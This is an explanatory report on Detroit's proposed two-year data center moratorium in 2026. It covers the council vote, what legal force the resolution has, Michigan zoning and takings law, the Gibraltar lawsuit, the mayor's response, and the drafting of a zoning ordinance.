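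The two opponents were the council's leaders, President James Tate Jr. and President Pro Tem Coleman Young II. Both objected to the length of the pause. Tate said that "it shouldn't take us two years to investigate this issue" and suggested six months to a year. He also asked his colleagues to send the resolution back to a committee, or to postpone the vote until members had held a general discussion of the subject, saying the council had not yet "ventured into a conversation in full detail."

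Young accepted that data centers raised legitimate concerns but thought technology could speed up the research. "You can go on ChatGPT and figure out this information in two minutes," he said.

An attempt to shorten the moratorium to one year failed, according to Axios, which did not report who proposed the change or how members voted on it. The council then approved the two-year version 6-2.

| Vote | Members |
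|--|--|
| Yes (6) | Scott Benson, Latisha Johnson, Denzel McCampbell, Gabriela Santiago-Romero, Mary Waters and one other member |
| No (2) | James Tate Jr., Coleman Young II |
| Absent (1) | Angela Whitfield-Calloway |

News reports do not list all six supporters, but they name the two opponents and the one absentee on the nine-member council, so Waters must have voted for the resolution. She was still making up her mind about data centers themselves. A week later she told Shaykhet that she was "always reluctant to say outright no" before she knew all the facts, but that her research so far suggested data centers were bad for Detroit's communities. She was especially worried about electricity and water, which she called residents' two highest bills.

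Several supporters said they had not decided whether Detroit should have data centers, and neither opponent is on record as rejecting a pause altogether, so the vote was not for or against data centers themselves. Tate's suggestion of six months to a year could also have led to a moratorium. The council might well have passed a one-year request unanimously, and a unanimous vote would have been harder for the mayor to set aside.

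Tate had a good point about procedure. The planning commission had scheduled half an hour for data centers, and by his account the council had never discussed them in full. But the resolution only asked the mayor to act, so a mistake in it would have been easy to correct. Waiting also carried some risk, because the city had already received a data center bid and had no rules for data centers.

On March 19, two days after the vote, Deputy Director Chris Gulock told the City Planning Commission that the council had "voted to approve a two-year moratorium" and that the signed resolution had gone to the mayor for a decision (Detroit City Planning Commission, *City Planning Commission Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The quoted wording could give the impression that a moratorium was already in effect. Gulock also said that the commission's staff would write a report on concerns about data centers.

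### Was two years too long?

The best evidence for Tate and Young's position is in the Detroit City Planning Commission's March 5 slides, which describe moratoriums as temporary pauses of "2 to 6 months" for reviewing regulations and protections. The two-year halt in Benson's resolution was at least four times as long.

Other communities' pauses were also shorter. Lyon Township's was to run until September 8. Officials hoped to adopt zoning changes on land, water and energy use by then, though one speaker at the meeting called the work "a heavy lift." Ypsilanti approved two pauses at once, a 60-day emergency ordinance and a 365-day resolution, according to WEMU's *City of Ypsilanti passes data center moratorium* (2026). The statewide halt that Wortz proposed would have lasted about 13 months.

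Detroit could also start its research with the recent data center guidance listed in the slides, which comes from the American Planning Association, the University of Michigan, Michigan State University and the NAACP. Young was right that such general information is quick to find, and an AI system can summarize it in minutes. But the city cannot use a chatbot to find out how much spare capacity DTE has near a particular site unless DTE has published the figure. A chatbot also cannot hold a public hearing or settle a disagreement between residents and a developer, and these steps take up much of the time in writing an ordinance.

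The planners' estimate was probably too low for Detroit. Even a narrow zoning amendment needs drafting, a commission hearing and a council vote, and the city's last broad package of changes had moved slowly. The commission had not released draft language by September 1, five and a half months after the resolution passed. A six-month moratorium that began on the day of the vote would have expired on September 17, leaving little time for the remaining steps.

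But Benson's schedule was much shorter than two years. By April he was aiming for a zoning policy by the end of 2026, about nine months after the vote. He kept that goal over the summer, when the lack of a moratorium gave him reason to hurry. If nine months was realistic, a one-year pause would have been long enough.

The case for two years is stronger if the city meant to do original research before writing the rules. Measuring noise, modeling the local grid and consulting neighborhoods could easily take a year. Some participants in the work that followed found it rushed. The Detroit People's Platform, a social justice group, left one of Benson's working groups partly because it had so little time to develop recommendations. Benson disagreed that the time was too short.

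A longer pause will also lead some developers to build elsewhere, so the city will lose their tax revenue. It also makes a company planning a small, uncontroversial data center wait as long as one planning a huge campus. These drawbacks were probably minor in March 2026, since the only proposal known to be pending was the one for Shoemaker Street, but they would have grown if more companies had become interested in Detroit.

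On balance, Tate's upper figure of one year fits the evidence better than two years or six months, especially if the council could have extended the pause when work was unfinished. Two years would have been easier to defend if the resolution had said who would do the study and what they would deliver in the first year.

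## What force the resolution has in law

The resolution was a request to the mayor, so it did not legally bar city officials from issuing data center permits, whether it asked for a pause of six months or two years. But six council members voted for it, and six votes were enough to pass a binding pause and override a veto.

### What the council can order

Detroit's charter is in effect the city's constitution. The version that the City of Detroit (2018) posted online makes the council the legislative body, which acts mainly through ordinances and resolutions. An ordinance sets "a permanent rule for the conduct of government." A resolution expresses a decision, directs a particular action or approves a single event. The council needs an ordinance to change the city code, which includes the zoning rules, or to create a prohibition with a penalty. A data center ban that the city could enforce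 against builders would almost certainly require an ordinance.

Some resolutions do have legal force. The city cannot sell land without the council's approval by resolution, so the council could have blocked a sale of the Shoemaker Street site. If the administration had chosen the data center bid, the sale would still have needed a majority vote of the members present.

The council has no such power over permits. The charter gives the mayor control of the executive branch, and her department directors serve at her pleasure. Except in inquiries and investigations, council members must deal with her staff "solely through the Mayor" and may not give them orders, publicly or privately.

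Both clauses of the resolution are best read as requests. The second sounds like an order because it drops the word "urges," but under this rule the council had no authority to give that order.

In the first clause, the council asked Sheffield to "enact" a moratorium, but in Detroit the council enacts laws. The mayor can propose an ordinance, sign one, or tell her departments how to work within the existing code. She probably cannot suspend part of the code on her own, so the council was better placed than she was to impose the moratorium.

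### Would six votes have overridden a veto?

Under the charter, most resolutions go to the mayor, as ordinances do. The city clerk had until March 23 to present this one, and Mayor Sheffield then had seven days to approve it, veto it with written reasons, or return it unsigned with an explanation. If she did nothing, the resolution would stand, but only as a request. Her signature would have shown political support but would not have made it an ordinance.

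A veto would have mattered much more for a binding measure. The council needs two-thirds of the members serving to override a veto, which is six votes when all nine seats are filled. Angela Whitfield-Calloway's absence on March 17 did not lower that number, because she was still serving.

| Council action | Required majority | Votes needed on March 17, with eight members present |
|--|--|--|
| Pass an ordinary ordinance | More than half of members present | 5 |
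| Make that ordinance effective on publication | Two-thirds of members serving | 6 |
| Pass an emergency ordinance the day a member introduces it | Two-thirds of members present | 6 |
| Override a veto | Two-thirds of members serving | 6 |

The six supporters therefore had just enough votes to pass a binding pause over the mayor's veto. All six would have had to vote for it again, since the council must reconsider a vetoed measure within a week of receiving the veto.

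The members who supported the resolution might not have voted for an ordinance. Several had not made up their minds about data centers, and a request to the mayor carried less risk than a law that a developer could challenge. But James Tate and Coleman Young had objected to the two-year length, so a shorter ordinance might have gained one or both of their votes.

### Routes to a binding pause

The council could have passed a moratorium as an emergency or regular ordinance, or amended the zoning ordinance. The mayor could also have issued an order, though with less legal effect.

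| Route | Who must act | Notice and hearing | Main legal weakness |
|--|--|--|--|
| Emergency ordinance | Council, subject to veto | None before passage | The city must show an emergency |
| Ordinary moratorium ordinance | Council, subject to veto | A public hearing with at least 5 days' notice, or 15 if it counts as zoning | A court may find that the city skipped zoning procedure |
| Zoning text amendment | Planning commission, then council, subject to veto | Public hearings, with 15 days' notice | The new rules may exclude data centers entirely |
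| Mayoral order | Mayor | None for instructions to staff | The mayor cannot rewrite the code |

#### Emergency ordinance

The council can pass an emergency ordinance at the meeting where a member introduces it, and the mayor has 24 hours to veto it. But the text must describe a public emergency "in clear and specific terms," and the ordinance lapses on the 61st day unless the council enacts it again, so a two-year pause would require 13 consecutive enactments.

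Ypsilanti passed both a 60-day emergency ordinance and a 365-day resolution on the same subject, while Detroit's council passed only the equivalent of the resolution. Sixty days is the longest Ypsilanti's charter allows for an emergency ordinance, but the city can renew it as it runs out. According to WEMU, the ordinance is binding law, so it would give the city a better defense against a developer's lawsuit, while the council used the resolution to tell the administration what it wants.

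Proving an emergency may be difficult. A California court found too little evidence of a current and immediate threat to justify Imperial County's emergency moratorium (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The ruling applied California law and does not bind a Michigan court, but Detroit would have had a similar problem in March because the only known proposal was a bid for land that the city could refuse to sell. Ypsilanti had no known proposal, and its community services director, Joe Meyers, pointed instead to a large manufacturing plant that had recently come up for sale.

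#### Ordinary moratorium ordinance

An ordinary ordinance takes longer but can cover the whole two years. The City of Detroit's *City Ordinances Enacted and Codified into City Code* describes the usual steps. The city's lawyers approve the draft's form, a council committee discusses it and holds a public hearing, and the full council votes. The clerk must publish notice at least five days before the hearing, or 15 days for a zoning ordinance, as state law requires.

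It is unclear which notice period applies to a moratorium. A moratorium might not change the text of the zoning ordinance, but it would suspend part of what the ordinance allows, so a developer could argue that it amounts to a zoning change. A careful city would give the 15 days' notice and also send the draft to its planning commission for a hearing. This would add some weeks but remove an easy ground for a lawsuit.

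#### Zoning text amendment

A text amendment is the slowest route but the hardest to challenge on procedural grounds. The council could use it to define data centers, bar them from some districts and require a public hearing in others. It could also make the rules temporary, though permanent rules would remove the need for a pause.

#### Mayoral order

A mayor can act fastest because she doesn't need a vote. On September 19, 2025, Mayor Cara Spencer of St. Louis issued Executive Order No. 92, which directed city departments to develop a framework for regulating data centers. According to the City of St. Louis's *Proposed Data Center Regulations*, planning staff then wrote a report and a draft zoning amendment with the building, water and health departments, among others. The city's planning commission held a hearing on the draft on February 11, 2026, less than five months after the order.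 More than 120 people attended in person or online, and more than 50 commented.

The city's account describes an order to prepare rules and mentions no halt on permits. Changing the zoning code still required an amendment. Sheffield could have issued a similar order as soon as she received the resolution, and it could have named an author for the study and set a deadline, neither of which the resolution did.

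An order to stop issuing permits would be harder to defend. Under Detroit's charter, a department must usually give four weeks' notice and hold a hearing before adopting a rule for its dealings with the public. The rule can only set procedures and may not make a substantive change that requires an ordinance. In a declared emergency, a department can put a rule into effect without the usual process, but only for up to seven days.

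Sheffield had a more modest option than a moratorium under the existing code, which does not list data centers. She could have asked permitting staff to consider whether a new data center fits any existing category. If it did not, it would be a conditional use, allowed only in the M4 and M5 industrial districts, and the developer could not build by right. Staff would need a sound reason for the classification, since a developer could appeal it.

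### Limits in state and federal law

Even a properly passed moratorium must comply with the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, the state law that gives cities their zoning power. The act does not expressly provide for a moratorium in a city that already has zoning, but it allows a community preparing its first zoning ordinance to adopt interim rules for a year, with up to two more years of renewals. A city could cite this as a sign that the legislature accepts temporary controls during planning, though a developer could answer that the legislature allowed them only for places with no zoning.

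Lawyers who have discussed data center moratoriums mostly side with the cities. In Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026), Michael Homier, who advises Michigan municipalities, called it perfectly reasonable to use a moratorium to develop new regulations. Brian Connolly, a real estate researcher at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit that courts tend to uphold a moratorium that responds to a new land use, although a city can get into legal trouble by extending one indefinitely. Both men were discussing the reasons for a pause, but a city with good reasons can still lose in court if it uses the wrong procedure.

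#### Excluding a land use

Section 207 of the act forbids zoning that has the effect of "totally prohibiting" a land use when there is a demonstrated need for it in the community or the surrounding area. The rule does not apply if the use is unlawful or if the community has no appropriate place for it.

The developer and landowners who sued Saline Township made this kind of claim, called exclusionary zoning, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. The township's settlement shows how much pressure such a claim can put on a small community, but it left no ruling on whether a community must make room for data centers.

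It is also uncertain how the rule would apply to a two-year pause in Detroit. A developer would have to show a need for data centers in or near the city, perhaps by pointing to signed customers. The city could reply that small data centers already operate there and that a pause with an end date is not a total prohibition. If the developer proposed a 250-acre campus, the city could add that it has no suitable site. That argument would be much weaker against a single building, because Detroit has a lot of vacant industrial land.

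#### Vested rights

A developer with a vested right can finish a project under the old rules after the city changes them. Since *City of Lansing v. Dawley*, a 1929 Michigan Supreme Court decision, the state's courts have generally required both a building permit and substantial construction to establish this right. Buying land, commissioning plans and filing an application are not enough, however much they cost.

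In a current North Carolina case, the plaintiff says it spent more than $11 million on its project and relies on a zoning permit that the county issued before its moratorium, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). In Michigan, a company that had spent the same amount without starting construction would probably have no vested right.

Michigan courts normally apply the zoning rules in force when they decide a case, but they may find bad faith and refuse to apply a change if the city made it only to defeat a particular project. A city is much less vulnerable to this argument if it starts work on its rules before anyone applies for a permit.

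#### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a regulation sometimes counts as a taking. The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a development plan. The landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking.

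The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 6-3. It held that courts must look at the circumstances of each moratorium, including the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The majority wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," but it declined to make one year a fixed limit.

A two-year pause in Detroit would be long enough to invite that skepticism. But the Tahoe landowners could build almost nothing, while an owner in Detroit could still build a warehouse, a factory or anything else the code allowed. A claim for compensation would probably fail unless the owner had an unusually large loss or the city kept extending the pause.

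A lawsuit can change a government's decision before a court rules. *Machines Fight Back* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, describes a federal suit that sought $100 million over a moratorium in Hill County, Texas. According to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026), the county responded by rescinding the moratorium and adopting a new approval procedure.

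### The Gibraltar lawsuit

The Michigan case closest to Detroit's is in Gibraltar, a city of just under 5,000 people also in Wayne County. In February 2026, the company Raeden applied to put a 100-megawatt data center in an existing building on the former McLouth Steel property. According to a city fact sheet, the property's zoning permits a data center, so the planning commission only had to review whether the site plan complied with the zoning ordinance.

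On March 9, Gibraltar's council passed a one-year moratorium, effective immediately. Planet Detroit quoted the moratorium's text as a "blanket prohibition" on establishing, using or approving data centers in the city, though the moratorium also has a waiver provision. Raeden and the landowner, Cal Realty, sued in federal court on August 17. Cal Realty has agreed to sell Raeden the property if the city approves the data center.

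The companies suing Gibraltar argue that the city adopted its moratorium to block their pending application. They say in their complaint that nothing in Gibraltar's charter "requires or permits zoning ordinance amendment by resolution" (Oladimeji, 2026, *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*). They also claim that the moratorium violates the city's zoning ordinance and the Zoning Enabling Act's limits on banning a land use. Raeden's president, Jason Green, told WXYZ that the company wants the city to review its application under the existing code and is not seeking to bypass review (*Data center developer sues Gibraltar claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*).

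The companies' best argument may be that the council needed an ordinance, not a resolution. Cities generally have to amend an ordinance with another ordinance, and if the existing zoning permits a data center on the site, a measure that forbids one everywhere in the city looks like a zoning amendment. The city could reply that it only postponed its review and left the zoning unchanged, but the words "blanket prohibition" make that harder to argue.

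The timing is more ambiguous. When the moratorium passed, Council Member Kathy LaPointe said the planning commission needed time to do its work and "not get pressured into making a fast-track decision," which she knew the developer was anxious to have. Both sides can cite this remark, the companies as proof that the council was targeting their project and the city as proof that it wanted time to plan. Connolly thought it natural for a local government to wait to act until there is some threat that a new use is "actually coming to town." He also suspected that Raeden had sued partly to bring the city to the negotiating table.

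A ruling in Tennessee may help Gibraltar defend against any claim that it deprived the companies of a property right. In October 2026, a federal judge largely dismissed the developer DC BLOX's suit over a moratorium in Nashville, Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported that the developer had been inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the developer may be able to file again. The decision does not bind the Michigan court, but the same federal appeals court covers both states.

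Gibraltar declined to comment on the suit and had not responded to the complaint when Planet Detroit reported on it in August. The case went to Judge Robert White. Searches through early December 2026 found no answer from the city or ruling. A defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, or 60 if it waives formal delivery, so the city may well have answered without news coverage.

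If Raeden wins, other Michigan cities that imposed moratoriums by resolution could face legal challenges. Detroit's resolution only requested a halt, so the ruling would matter there only if the city used that request as a reason to refuse a permit.

### If Detroit had refused a permit in April

Suppose a developer applied in April 2026 to build a data center on privately owned industrial land. Permitting staff matched it to a use that the code allows by right, and the plans met every other requirement, but the department refused the permit and gave the council's resolution as its only reason.

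The developer would probably win an appeal of that refusal. The Zoning Enabling Act requires a city to approve a site plan that complies with the zoning ordinance, other applicable ordinances, properly adopted planning documents, and state and federal law. A resolution asking the mayor for a moratorium is none of these. The developer could also argue that the charter bars the council from giving orders to permitting staff, so the department had no order to follow.

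The city's best reply would be that the mayor, who controls the department, had decided to pause permits, not the council. But this would contradict the reason in the refusal letter, and her control of the staff does not let her change the zoning code. The city could also argue that staff had misclassified the data center, which needed a public hearing. If the city were right, the developer might win only a hearing instead of a permit.

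The table separates the points that existing law settles from those that depend on inference.

| Question | Developer's argument | City's argument | How settled is it? |
|--|--|--|--|
| Did the resolution change the zoning rules? | No, that takes an ordinance | The council had made its wishes clear | Settled for the developer by the charter |
| Could the department refuse a complying plan? | State law requires approval | The project needed a hearing first | The duty to approve is settled, but the classification is open to dispute |
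| Did the developer have a vested right? | It applied under the existing rules | It had no permit and had built nothing | Settled for the city by Michigan case law |
| Was the refusal a total prohibition? | The council wanted to stop all data centers | Any pause was temporary, and the city already has data centers | Inference: the city has the better argument |
| Does the city owe compensation? | The delay was costly | It was short, and other uses remained | No automatic taking is settled; that the claim would fail is inference |

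The developer would normally go first to the Board of Zoning Appeals. The council appoints the board's members, but they have to apply the zoning ordinance. If the board upheld the refusal, the developer could take the case to a state court.

The developer could win the appeal and still be unable to build the data center. The council could pass a moratorium ordinance while the case was pending, and the developer would have no vested right against it. The developer would then have to show that the council acted in bad faith. The city could point out that it began discussing a moratorium in February, before this developer applied, which is better evidence of a planning purpose than Gibraltar has.

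The resolution could help the city show in court why it later passed an ordinance, but it would be a poor reason for refusing a permit. A department that wanted more time in April would have done better to cite an unmet requirement in the zoning code, such as a missing document or a hearing the project still needed.

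## The mayor's response, March to December 2026

Mayor Sheffield's spokesman said in March that she would decide on the council's request. In July, he said she had not decided. News searches through early December 2026 found no report of a later decision.

### What her office said

Sheffield had been mayor for less than three months when the March resolution passed, after serving as the council's president. On the day of the vote, her spokesman, John Roach, told BridgeDetroit that she knew about the resolution and, once she had an official copy, would "fully vet the request" and decide in the best interest of Detroiters. She would do so "out of respect for her governing partners," presumably the council. Roach emailed Michigan Public nearly the same statement the next day. About a week after the vote, her office told Shaykhet that it was vetting the request.

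Roach gave no date for a decision. The charter gave Sheffield seven days to act on the resolution itself, a period that should have ended by March 30. News reports mention no signature, veto or written explanation. If she let the period pass, she had no further legal deadline for answering the request.

Some coverage made Sheffield's choice sound more formal than it was. In late April, Planet Detroit wrote that she would decide whether to sign the "moratorium passed by Detroit City Council," though the time for signing had probably passed by then.

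On July 1, three and a half months after the vote, Roach told BridgeDetroit that the mayor had not yet decided. Later that month, BridgeDetroit again reported that she was undecided, citing what her office had said "this month," which may have been the July 1 statement or a new one.

Two other officials have given secondhand accounts of the administration's views, neither of which commits the mayor to a moratorium. Marcell Todd, the planning commission's director, told the council in March that the administration and the commission were "quite concerned" about events surrounding data centers. Sheffield's staff later joined Scott Benson's working group on data center rules, and Benson said they would not support anything that harmed the environment or residents' air quality.

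Sheffield had still not adopted the moratorium by September 1, when Planet Detroit published the latest report on her position, *Environmental groups call for Detroit data center moratorium as city develops ordinance* (Allnutt, 2026). Searches found no remarks about the moratorium in her own words, so her reasons are unknown. She may have made a decision since then that no news outlet covered.

### The informal permit pause

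Eric Fazzini, the planner who presented the March 5 slides, wrote in an August 5 report that the administration "has effectively paused the permitting of new principal use data centers" while the planning commission and council considered the issue.

That sentence, which Allnutt quoted, is the main public evidence for the pause. Fazzini does not work for the mayor, but he was probably well placed to know about the practice because planning and building officials were working together that summer to identify the city's existing data centers. Searches found no written order or public confirmation from the mayor or her permitting department.

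The word "effectively" also leaves some doubt about how the pause works. Permitting staff could be refusing applications, accepting them without acting on them, or telling companies to wait for the new rules. Nobody may have applied yet, and Fazzini may have been describing what staff would do if someone did. The difference would matter to a developer, who can appeal a refusal but might have nothing to appeal if staff only advised it to wait.

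#### What it covers

The pause would apply to a company that wanted to build a facility full of servers and rent them out, but not to a hospital that added a server room for its own records. The word "new" suggests that existing data centers can still get permits for repairs, but it's unclear whether one could double in size.

Fazzini's description has no size threshold, so a small co-location site serving local businesses would apparently have to wait as long as a 50-megawatt AI data center.

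No news report identifies an application that the pause delayed or stopped. The Shoemaker Street proposal was a bid for city land, and it was no longer active by July. Google considered the former Packard Plant for its 1-gigawatt project but concluded that the 38-acre site was too small.

The city has some control over the Packard site even without a permit pause, because it owns part of the land. Wayne County foreclosed on some parcels for unpaid taxes in 2022, and the city received them after they failed to sell at auction, Roach told Planet Detroit. In February 2026, Sheffield's administration ended a plan that her predecessor, Mike Duggan, had announced for affordable housing, an indoor skate park and a large industrial building on 28 acres there. Planet Detroit's account does not connect that decision to data centers.

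#### How it differs from a declared moratorium

On March 24, a week after Detroit's vote, the city council in Wixom, a suburb northwest of Detroit, approved a six-month moratorium on data centers. According to the City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance*, the halt applies to every stage from "consideration" to construction and installation.

| | Detroit's informal permit pause | The moratorium Detroit's council requested | Wixom's moratorium |
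|--|--|--|--|
| Scope | New principal-use data centers | Any data center | Any data center |
| Length | While the commission and council consider the issue | Two years, with no start date | Six months |
| Public notice | A sentence in a planner's report | None specified | A council resolution, described on the city's website |
| How it could end early | The administration resumes issuing permits | Not specified | The council votes to end it |

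With a fixed end date, developers know when they can apply and officials have a deadline. Lansing's council, for example, will not consider new data center proposals until January 25, 2027 (Nelson, 2026, *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*). Pontiac's moratorium also expires in January, and city leaders were rushing to write rules before then (Sherman, 2026, *Pontiac's data center moratorium expires in January*).

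Detroit's informal permit pause has no end date. This helps the planners because the pause will not expire before they finish drafting the ordinance. But developers cannot tell whether it will last two months or two years, and if work on the ordinance stalled, it would be hard to tell whether officials were still "considering" the issue.

The pause would also be much easier to reverse, because the administration could resume issuing permits, or exempt one company, without a vote or an announcement. Residents might not find out until construction began, especially if staff decided that the code allowed the project by right and so held no hearing.

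A chief executive can order a pause without waiting for lawmakers, as New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, did in Executive Order No. 62. The order requires the state's environmental agency to hold certain approvals for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), it exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also applies only to discretionary approvals, which officials have some freedom to refuse.

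Sheffield could not simply copy this order, because a governor's authority over state environmental approvals differs from a mayor's authority over city building permits. But she could have published staff instructions with a size threshold and exemptions, at least for projects that needed a hearing. Developers and residents would then have known which projects had to wait.

### The July 15 letter

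Two weeks after Roach said that Sheffield had not made a decision, nine environmental justice and community groups and three elected officials wrote to her. They asked for a moratorium to give the city more time to develop a data center policy that would protect residents. The groups included the Great Lakes Environmental Law Center, Detroit Future City, the Eastside Community Network and the Sierra Club's Michigan chapter. The officials were U.S. Representative Rashida Tlaib, State Senator Stephanie Chang and Council Member Gabriela Santiago-Romero.

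Tlaib and Chang have no vote in city government, so their signatures added political pressure but no legal force. Santiago-Romero had already voted for the March resolution, and she could have proposed a binding ordinance to the council without waiting for the mayor.

The Eastside Community Network had just started a study group for east side residents, which planned to meet every two weeks and hoped to report by late summer or early fall on what would be best for the neighborhood. The network had reason to want more time because the planning commission's staff were already drafting the ordinance, and the residents' findings might arrive too late to influence the first version.

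Planet Detroit's account of the letter does not give a length for the proposed moratorium. A moratorium from July 15 to December 31, when Benson hoped to have an ordinance, would have lasted five and a half months. That is slightly less than the shortest pause James Tate suggested in March, so the main objection to the two-year request would not have applied. But the signatories were asking for more time, so they might not have accepted Benson's schedule.

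Searches found no reply from the mayor. Three weeks after the letter, Fazzini reported the informal permit pause, which gave the signatories part of what they wanted. Planet Detroit did not report when the pause began, so there is no evidence that the letter caused it.

### Residents' comments to the mayor

Sheffield had also heard from residents through her Rise Higher survey, which she said would help the city shape its priorities. Hundreds of Detroiters used it to say they opposed data centers, Planet Detroit reported.

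The survey shows that opposition went beyond the few dozen people who attended meetings. It doesn't show what most Detroiters think, because people chose whether to take it and those with strong views are usually more likely to respond. An advocacy group can also encourage its supporters to take part. Even 1,000 opponents would be less than 1% of the city's population, though many people who didn't respond may have agreed with them.

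Planet Detroit did not report how many people took the survey, which would show what share objected. Five hundred objections would be half of 1,000 responses but only 5% of 10,000. The objections would be a stronger sign of concern if the survey asked only about general priorities and hundreds of people raised data centers unprompted.

An online petition, *Demand Detroit Pass a Data Center Moratorium*, makes a more specific request. It had 439 signatures in early September, though the signers may not all live in Detroit. It says that Sheffield "still hasn't acted" on the council's vote. She had not acted on the formal request, but the petition does not mention the permit pause that Fazzini had reported a month earlier. It also describes the vote as one "for a two-year pause," although the council had only asked the mayor for one.

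The survey comments and the petition measure somewhat different things. An opponent of data centers may want a permanent ban and see little use in a pause, and someone who would welcome a small, well-regulated one might still want the city to write its rules first.

### The arguments over a formal moratorium

Supporters of a formal moratorium mostly argued that the city should not approve data centers before it had rules for them. Michelle Martinez, who directs the University of Michigan's Tishman Center for Social Justice and the Environment, took part in the working group's environmental discussions. She told Planet Detroit that Detroit should take its time with the ordinance and that it needed a moratorium until the rules were in place.

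Benson had proposed the moratorium, and without one he worked quickly on an ordinance with health, environmental and financial protections. When he warned in late July that the city had no protection against a well-funded developer, he did not mention the informal permit pause. He may not have known about it, it may not have begun yet, or he may have thought an unwritten practice was not enough.

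Tate and Coleman Young had stated their objections before the March vote. Searches found no argument from the administration against a moratorium.

Some of Benson's own remarks make a moratorium seem less urgent, although he did not offer them as reasons against it. He told BridgeDetroit in July that hyperscale data centers had no political support in Detroit and that residents did not want them. He also said that the city lacked the land for them and that DTE lacked the capacity to serve them. "To me, that's a big sigh of relief," he said. Fazzini also noted in the August report that the city lacks the high-voltage transmission lines such projects need.

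These obstacles might not stop a data center of 20 or 50 megawatts on private industrial land. If Sheffield had issued a written declaration, the owner of such a site would have known what the city was pausing and for how long. But if the zoning code allowed the project by right, neither a declaration nor the informal permit pause could have replaced an ordinance.

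## Drafting a zoning ordinance, April to December 2026

On April 10, 24 days after the vote, Scott Benson convened a working group to help shape permanent zoning rules for data centers, although Mayor Sheffield had not yet answered the council's request. He wanted the council to pass the rules by December 31. The City Planning Commission began drafting them in June. Searches through early December 2026 found no published draft, public hearing or vote.

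### Benson's working group

The group first met over Zoom for an hour. According to BridgeDetroit reporter Christine Ferretti, Benson asked participants to help estimate how large a footprint data centers might have in Detroit, look at how similar cities were handling proposals, and advise on zoning. City planning, building, health and water officials attended, as did staff from the council and the mayor's office. David Bell, who directs the department that issues building permits, said he would send staff to later meetings.

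Participants differed on how fast to move. Julie Jozwiak of DTE said that "timing is critical" and that cities such as Southfield, a neighboring suburb, would "gladly take the business," though she saw value in looking at protections first. Representatives of development groups also hoped for a quick process. Erma Leaphart, an organizer for the Sierra Club's Michigan chapter, agreed that Detroit needed development but wanted the city to take time to weigh the social, environmental and financial effects. She thought Detroit, as Michigan's largest city, was competitive enough not to measure itself against others.

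Detroit does compete with neighboring communities for mid-sized data centers, since a company could get nearly the same location just outside the city. But companies also benefit from knowing the rules before they buy land, and Detroit had none for data centers.

Marcell Todd, the planning commission's director, said nine months would be ample time to write a policy. He said the city should take the same time and care with data centers as it had with its rules for casinos and marijuana businesses. But his staff had other large jobs. The city was revising its master plan, and they were leading ZoneDetroit, the city's rewrite of its whole zoning ordinance.

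The group planned to meet again on May 8, but that meeting seems not to have taken place. BridgeDetroit reported in July that the full group had met only twice, and the meetings on April 10 and June 12 account for both. Four committees did much of the detailed work, and each had also met twice by early July. Leaphart led the committee on public health and environmental impact, the only one named in news reports.

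Benson said the planning commission began drafting after the June 12 meeting. By then the group had quickly agreed that hyperscale data centers did not belong in Detroit. News reports do not describe final written recommendations, so it is hard to tell how much of the group's other advice reached the planners.

### The dispute over who had a say

The invitation list for the April meeting had 33 names. Six were from DTE, two from the Detroit Economic Growth Corp., which promotes business investment in the city, and two from labor unions involved in building data centers. One was an environmental advocate. Planet Detroit took these figures from an agenda that the Detroit People's Platform had obtained from Benson's office.

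Its report does not say who the other 22 were. Judging by who attended, many were probably city officials, so companies and unions may not have been a majority. Attendance also differed from the list. Benson counted about 40 people at the meeting, and BridgeDetroit reported that some represented environmental groups.

Still, ten of the 33 people on the list came from organizations that promote development or stand to gain from data centers, and only one was an environmental advocate. The planners needed DTE's help because only the utility knows how much power it can deliver to a site. It is less clear why that took six people, or why the list had so few who could speak for residents near a possible site.

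The Detroit People's Platform told council members that the group was not inclusive or transparent enough, and later withdrew from the health and environmental committee. Eden Bloom, an environmental advocate affiliated with the organization, said it withdrew because committee members had trouble reaching a consensus and had too little time to develop recommendations.

Michelle Martinez of the University of Michigan, who served on the same committee, said the committee had no process for public input on the ordinance. The main group had been meeting since April, but her committee did not start until June. She told Planet Detroit it was "pretty frustrating" to join "ostensibly after the ink had dried."

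The dates support her complaint about timing. If the committee first met in June and the commission began drafting after June 12, the committee had less than two weeks before the drafting started. Its members could still send suggestions during the summer, but the draft would already have been under way.

Benson called the process "transparent and welcoming" and said the committee leaders were responsible for getting feedback from the community. He also argued that critics were focusing on the wrong body, because the planning commission was writing the ordinance. He said residents who wanted to influence it should "get involved now" with the commission, which would hold public hearings.

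His working group has no formal power, as he says, but it reached its most important conclusion, that hyperscale data centers should be excluded, before any public hearing. Residents can support or oppose a finished draft at a hearing, but they usually have more influence while staff are still deciding what to put in it.

Residents who took his advice in early July also had few chances to speak. The Detroit City Planning Commission canceled its July 16 meeting. Its July 30 agenda, *City Planning Commission Meeting* (2026), lists three hearings on individual properties and nothing on data centers, although anyone could raise the subject during general public comment. Todd discussed data centers at the August 6 meeting, and the commission canceled the next one, on September 3.

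### The Eastside Community Network's study group

Some east side residents were working on their own recommendations. At an April 28 town hall, the Eastside Community Network announced a study group that would start in May and report to city and state officials by the end of the summer. "Too often, things are imposed on our communities," said Ricky Ackerman, the nonprofit's chief program officer, according to Planet Detroit. He was referring to Stellantis's nearby assembly plant.

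The group started late and first met around the start of July. Only residents could join, so unlike Benson's group, it had no members representing the utility or city departments. This made it more independent but probably left it with less technical information, such as how much power DTE could supply to a particular block.

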